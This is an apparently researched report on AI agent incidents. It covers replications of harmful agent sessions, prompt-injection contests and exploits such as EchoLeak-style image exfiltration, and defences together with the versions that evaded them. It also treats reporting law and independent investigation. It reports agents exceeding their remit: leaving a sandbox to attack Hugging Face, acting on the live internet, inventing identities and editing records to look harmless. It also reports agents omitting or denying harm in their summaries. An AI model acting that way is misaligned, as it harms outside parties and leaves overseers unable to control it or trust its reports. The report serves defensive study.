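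Both products lost files in all three runs of one replication. Apple's iCloud had moved some documents off the computer and left empty placeholders. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. In the other nine replications, neither product caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. Both stopped to ask permission in the replication of the Replit incident.

This suggests that the test program didn't greatly exaggerate the danger for these models and incidents. It doesn't show that the products were safer than the test program, because the same two models did about as well there, with harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions. Three clean runs are weak evidence about any one incident, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. None of the ten tests was a prompt injection attack.

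### What lowered the harm

To find out why agents caused harm, Wang and colleagues chose the replications that each model repeated most often and changed one element at a time.

| Change to the rebuilt incident | Harmful sessions, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note of the same length as the warning | 83–98% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
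| The rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A note that gives the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |
| A warning that names the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |

The warning appeared after every tool output. In the replication of the Replit incident, the warning was that the tests drop the production database. It worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with the warning.

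Often, but not always, the agents had not seen the danger or the task itself called for the harmful step. When Wang and colleagues reran the harmful step, neither a last-minute warning nor any other change they tested halved the harm in 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49, so a warning can't be the only safeguard for those models.

Somebody also has to know about a hazard before writing a warning. The researchers knew about this one because they had created it. A company that knows its tests wipe the live database should give the tests a separate database instead of warning about the problem. Warnings seem most useful when a program can generate them, for example by listing everything a Terraform command is about to delete.

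Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports and the vendors' fixes. For some, they wrote a second version of the incident designed to get around the defence. The table pools the results for all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in versions designed to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
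| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The two columns cover different sets of incidents, so the increases are only approximate. The checks on tools failed mostly when they matched the form of an action and the new version changed only that form. One check blocked the paths listed in a site's robots.txt file as off limits to automated visitors. When Wang and colleagues moved the data to an unlisted path, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. Another check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but did not scan attachments.

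Data-flow tracking follows where information came from, so rewording a request makes less difference. In the sales office, such a system could block a confidential contract from leaving, whether the assistant pasted it into an email or attached it.

Matching can still work when it covers the thing that might change. In one replication, a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. The harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the description. The fingerprint check would have missed the malicious Postmark tool if only its code had changed.

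The perfect score for confirmation warrants more caution because the simulated user approved only what the task required. Real users can be tired or in a hurry, and they make mistakes, as Grigorev did when he approved the command that destroyed his platform. The result shows what confirmation could achieve with an ideal reviewer.

Confirmation may also stop agents from finishing their work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation (26%), compared with 94 of 234 with no defence (40%) and 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking (67%). But the other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without. The groups contain different replications, so these figures don't reliably measure how confirmation affects task completion.

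### Old exploits and attackers who adapt

Twelve of the replications rebuild published prompt injection attacks on shipped products, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. The five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions, partly because models have improved. Of the eight attacks that Wang and colleagues reran, no more than four worked on any of the five main models, while five later worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model.

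But the main runs also made the attacks look weaker than they were. The injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, and some rebuilds lacked details that the attacks depended on. The attacks also used fixed wording, whereas a real attacker can rewrite a message that fails.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which people attacked AI agents with indirect prompt injections. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and usually also keep the agent from revealing this in its final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus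 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants still beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). But they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers usually have to work out.

Those models are now old. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, included newer models among its targets and used AI agents as the attackers. Eight pairs of agents worked on each of 100 invented scenarios, sharing notes and their best attempts. They had up to 320 tries to make the target use a tool unrelated to its task.

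With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the agents succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full 320. They succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios against each of three models with downloadable weights. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash led the attack, no attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in the first 150 tries, so a test with only that attacker would have overstated the model's security.

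Many of the target actions were harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading, and a model might resist a plainly dangerous request more strongly. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Google's defences outside the model. They left those defences on in a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash, and a different attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. Gemini 3.6 Flash is an older model, so the result doesn't show how well Gemini 4 Argon would resist attacks with those defences on.

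### The message board

The intrusion at Hugging Face began when agents with impossible tasks found one another on a shared server. Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the escape that followed, because it depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems, but they could test whether agents would start using a message board that nobody had assigned to them.

One replication used 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half couldn't finish their task because their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a message board, and no rule forbade using it. All 35 agents without a key read other agents' posts, and 11 posted requests for help, the first 62 seconds after the first agent started. In the control, the same line of the file listed a read-only copy of some files instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted.

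The control shows that listing the board made a difference. The test also provides evidence on whether impossible tasks drove the agents to the board in July, which OpenAI's figures could only suggest. None of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board in any run, presumably because they didn't need help. So no agent passed a key to another, and the cooperation was limited to requests for help.

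The 70 agents could read one another's posts, so one early request may have prompted others. A statistical test that treats the agents as independent gives strong evidence for the result, but may overstate it for this reason. Repeating the run would provide better evidence than adding more agents to the same run.

Wang and colleagues also tried forbidding agents to message other workers, and 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The rule was not enough to prevent messaging, but these runs don't show how much difference it made, because they were larger and contained a sentence about scoring that was not in the original reports.

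### Unauthorised actions in a British test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes similar behaviour in July 2026, outside any planned replication. AISI, a British institute, was comparing two simulated networks on which seven models had to solve a hacking challenge. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet.

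AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which it credits more to human vigilance than to any technical barrier.

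The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed them on the last day, when data left through the anonymity network Tor, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a monitor to watch the agents as they worked.

Some prompts contained a mistake that led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. This resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test, but the mistake can't fully explain why agents exceeded their remit, because they also did so in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and it is unsure when they understood that they were dealing with real people.

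Without matched controls, the 122 runs can't show how much each of these conditions contributed. Researchers could find out by repeating the challenge on a simulated internet, using the correct prompt in half the runs and the faulty one in the rest.

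## How incidents are reported, investigated and fed back into assurance

AISI could identify the faulty prompt in its test because it had kept its own records. Most public reports of agent incidents come from people who lack such records or don't publish them. Wang and colleagues found that these reports usually omit the model version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the software that ran the agent, and the tool output that preceded the harmful action.

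Missing details can make a true report look false. Of the 51 claims that the five main models did not reproduce, 11 depended on a product detail that the reports had omitted. For four prompt injection exploits, the missing detail was that the product displays images in the agent's replies, which allows data to leak out, as in EchoLeak. When the missing details were restored, 8 of the 11 claims were reproduced.

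The records also help show which fix would work. Without the earlier conversation, nobody could tell whether Summer Yue's agent had lost her instruction or ignored it. Tool outputs show whether an agent had any sign of the danger. GPT-5.6-sol reviewed the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions and classified 64 as cases where a tool output had shown the agent the hazard beforehand. A clearer warning might have helped in the other 100, but preventing harm in the 64 would more likely have required limiting what the agent could do.

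An agent's own account is a poor substitute for these records. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm more than half the time, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 harmful sessions (37%). The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions, so what it wrote earlier was not much help either. A user who reads only the agent's summary may therefore not know there is anything to report. Investigators need to check the agent's account against the database, the sent mail and the network log.

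### A proposed format for security reports

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a list of 17 elements for reports of security incidents involving agents, based on input from 23 experts. Several elements come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened. A report would list the tools available to the agent and the tools it called, with the arguments and responses. It would also describe how much autonomy the agent was designed to have and how much it exercised, and how any agents working together were meant to be arranged and how they were arranged during the incident.

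Comparing a system's design with its actual arrangement is useful for assurance because an assurance case usually describes the design. Any difference between the two points to an assumption that may have been false. At OpenAI, for example, the design had agents working on separate tasks, but the actual arrangement included a message board with about 1,200 users.

Other elements record where outside data came from, what the agent read and changed, who delegated the task, and whose identity the agent used for each tool call. The email assistant's team would need all of these if an employee saved a hostile attachment and the assistant read it weeks later for someone else. The list omits the model's version, perhaps because it is meant to extend existing formats for AI systems. It includes authentication tokens, which would be dangerous to copy into a report while they still work, and a reference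 number for each token would usually be enough.

Detailed reports also create risks. An attacker could break into a system mainly to force its owner to disclose secrets in the report that follows. An attacker who knows the format could also design an attack that leaves no trace in the report. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest separate versions for the public, researchers reproducing the incident, and courts, with standard categories instead of free text where privacy matters. That seems sensible, as long as researchers get the fuller version. A category such as "prompt injection, data disclosed" would omit the details that Wang and colleagues had to restore.

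### Tracing an attack to its entry point

Even a good log may not show how an attack got in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives the example of GPT-Researcher, an application that searches for information and writes summaries, one of which contained false information. An analyst could use the log to rule out manipulated web pages and an invention by the model, which left a poisoned document in the application's knowledge base. But the log recorded only broad steps, and the false content might have entered through any of 1,518 function calls, which would take hours to check by hand.

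The Origin tool groups the parts of a program by the kind of source they deal with, so the analyst can search only the code that reads from the knowledge base. In eight attack incidents across five applications, it narrowed the search to the one correct call each time. If the program logged that call, the analyst can tell the user which file to delete. Otherwise, the analyst can tell the developers where to add a log entry before the next incident.

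Origin works on applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, and doesn't yet cover agents like OpenClaw, in which the model chooses what to do next. It looks for the point where malicious data entered, so it also can't help with incidents that involved no attacker.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some developers to report incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, and Counsel Stack's May 2026 copy of the reporting section has the same wording.

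| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Usually a national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
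| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, imminent danger | The same developers | Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

The days in the Article 73 row are maximums from the Act as adopted in 2024, which requires providers to report sooner if they can. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for the high-risk systems it covers. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

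The reporting duty in Article 73 also depends on serious harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent falls outside the duty unless it causes such harm, which would exclude most demonstrated attacks. The Act also requires high-risk systems to produce logs, which must be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs record tool calls or changes to memory. An attacker who gradually poisons an agent's memory could also go unnoticed until the early logs are gone.

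The Californian report gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can't request these reports under the state's public records law, but will get an anonymised annual summary. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027.

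SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but does not think the work is finished.

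The law's text is less clear than KQED's summary. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it requires no injury. The exclusion applies only to this fourth kind, and only to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

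A lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and the outside inquiry later found that agents had falsified transcripts. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that small test falsifications did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A clearer law would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not anyone is hurt and whatever the purpose of the test.

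Neither law would cover a typical leak from the sales office, because its assistant is not a high-risk system and the company has not trained a frontier model. If the leaked contract contained personal data, EU data protection law would normally require the company to notify a regulator within 72 hours. SB 53 only encourages reports about models below its threshold. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that covers smaller models too. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026, in which a worm powered by AI models that anyone can download and run locally changed its strategy as it spread.

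### The case for independent investigation

Working out why a model misbehaved often requires access that only its developer can give. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that developers log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would remove the cause.

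Which remedy will last depends on whether training contributed to the agents' attack on Hugging Face. If impossible tasks alone caused the attack, OpenAI could remove the tasks. But if training had taught the model to get around obstacles, the next model trained the same way might do so again, even in a repaired sandbox.

METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. For the deepest investigations, it suggests retraining a model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This works like a matched control but is much more expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it also suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. METR has an interest in the proposal because it is an obvious candidate to do this work.

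The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this because it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Redwood Research adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their remit. No one outside OpenAI has therefore confirmed its finding that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

METR's president told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have been observed to do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Voluntary access can't guarantee such facts, because a developer can refuse it after the worst incidents. *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that experts have called for a federal agency with the power to compel evidence. The agency would be modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board,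 which investigates American air accidents.

Aviation also shows how to encourage honest reporting. A 2014 EU regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and protects people who report honest mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues cite it as evidence that reporting can be made compulsory without punishing the reporter. American law likewise keeps the safety board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. OpenAI had no such protection when it published its account. But crashes are hard to hide and aircraft carry recorders built to survive them, whereas many leaks by agents leave no visible damage and some agents have altered their own records. An investigator of AI incidents would therefore need good logging rules as well as legal powers.

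Developers have real reasons to limit access, because transcripts can reveal unreleased models, training methods, customers' data and unfixed flaws. SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

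These are good reasons to limit what the public sees, but weaker reasons to limit what a vetted investigator sees, and they don't justify a veto over the investigator's conclusions. Anthropic had such a veto over METR's October review of its misalignment case. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators.

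### Revising the email assistant's case

Suppose researchers publish an attack like EchoLeak on another company's assistant. The sales office's case already has to be reopened after a published attack on a similar defence, so the team tries a version of it. A hostile email makes the assistant draft a reply containing an image whose web address includes part of a confidential contract. The employee's mail program loads the image when it displays the draft, so the text reaches an outside server before the employee has decided whether to send the reply.

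| Sub-claim | What happens to its evidence |
|---|---|
| Model's resistance | The 2% estimate may still be right for the attacks tested, but an attacker can reuse a wording that works |
| Limits on sending | The claim is false, because data left without an employee's approval |
| Monitoring | The 90% figure no longer applies, because the tests hid no disclosures in web addresses |
| Human confirmation | The trial results stand, but approval comes too late to stop this leak |

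With 1,000 dangerous messages a year, the model would produce up to 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 disclosing drafts. If all 20 used the new route and the monitor missed them, there would be 20 leaks a year, or 200 times the limit. Even if the monitor still stopped 90%, two would leak, which is 20 times the limit.

The company had wrongly assumed that data could leave only through the assistant's own tools. It had removed the assistant's web access and treated that hazard as closed, but the employee's mail program could still reach the web. Two other protections depended on the same assumption. One withdraws the assistant's sending tools when it summarises outside mail, and the other restricts confidential files to addresses verified by telephone. Neither would stop a mail program from loading an image. The payroll files are still safe, because the assistant can't open them.

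Sending the assistant the original EchoLeak email would be a weak test of a repair, because the model may refuse the request even if data can still get out. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the attack on any model they tried, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the injected request as an attack. The testers should write the drafts themselves, without the model, and include in each an image at a unique address on their own server. They should then open the drafts in every program the staff use, including those on phones. Any request to the server shows that data can still get out. As a control, they could include the same kind of address as plain text. A request for one of those would probably come from a security scanner that opens links, which is another way for data to get out.

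The simplest fix is to display drafts as plain text and block all outside images. Allowing images only from a list of approved sites would be more convenient, but EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both got past such lists.

The company should partly suspend use of the assistant until the repair passes the test, because the attack can be repeated and a pause means that staff write some replies themselves. The company could remove the assistant's access to confidential files the same day and let it keep answering routine questions. If it can't separate these functions, it should turn the assistant off.

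The team also has to find out whether anyone has already used the route. That requires logs of drafts as well as sent messages, because this leak never appears in sent mail. Six months of logs might not be enough, since a customer who learned of EchoLeak when it became public in June 2025 could have looked back only to December 2024.

### Cases that update continuously

Software could start much of this revision automatically. Lee and colleagues propose tying live measurements to claims, which resembles a practice recommended by UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. Engineers attach a measurement to each claim and set a value at which they treat the claim as violated. The sales office could measure how many planted drafts its staff approve each month, and how often mail programs contact unfamiliar sites while displaying drafts. If a measurement crossed its limit, the software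 would mark the claim, and every other claim that relied on the same assumption, as unsupported.

Past incidents could be rerun as tests on each new model version. Wang and colleagues designed their replications for this, and running the full set on one model costs between $0.54 and $47. A harm counts as a regression if earlier models never caused it and the new model causes it significantly more often than in the control. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cause harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had.

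The replications are public, so developers could train their models to pass them. Cotra raises this problem for alignment benchmarks, where it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to game the test. In a check for familiarity, three models saw the opening of each replication and identified the right incident only 12 times out of 108. This is mildly reassuring about the current models, but developers will also need some private tests.

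SB 53 requires large developers to describe what would make them update their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage catastrophic risks. They must review these frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But developers decide what triggers an update, and a yearly review is slow when a model may be replaced within months.

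Automatic updates also can't detect a change in something that nobody measures. Before the attack, the sales office would have had no reason to count image requests, so its software would have kept showing the case as sound. Incident reports from other companies are one of the few ways to learn about such gaps, so the missing product details matter.

A trigger also needs a default action, because people can receive an alert and let the activity continue, as OpenAI's staff did during a test in June 2026. At the sales office, the software could cut off access to confidential files whenever the claim about limits on sending is no longer supported. It could then restore access only when the person who accepted the residual risk approves the revised case.
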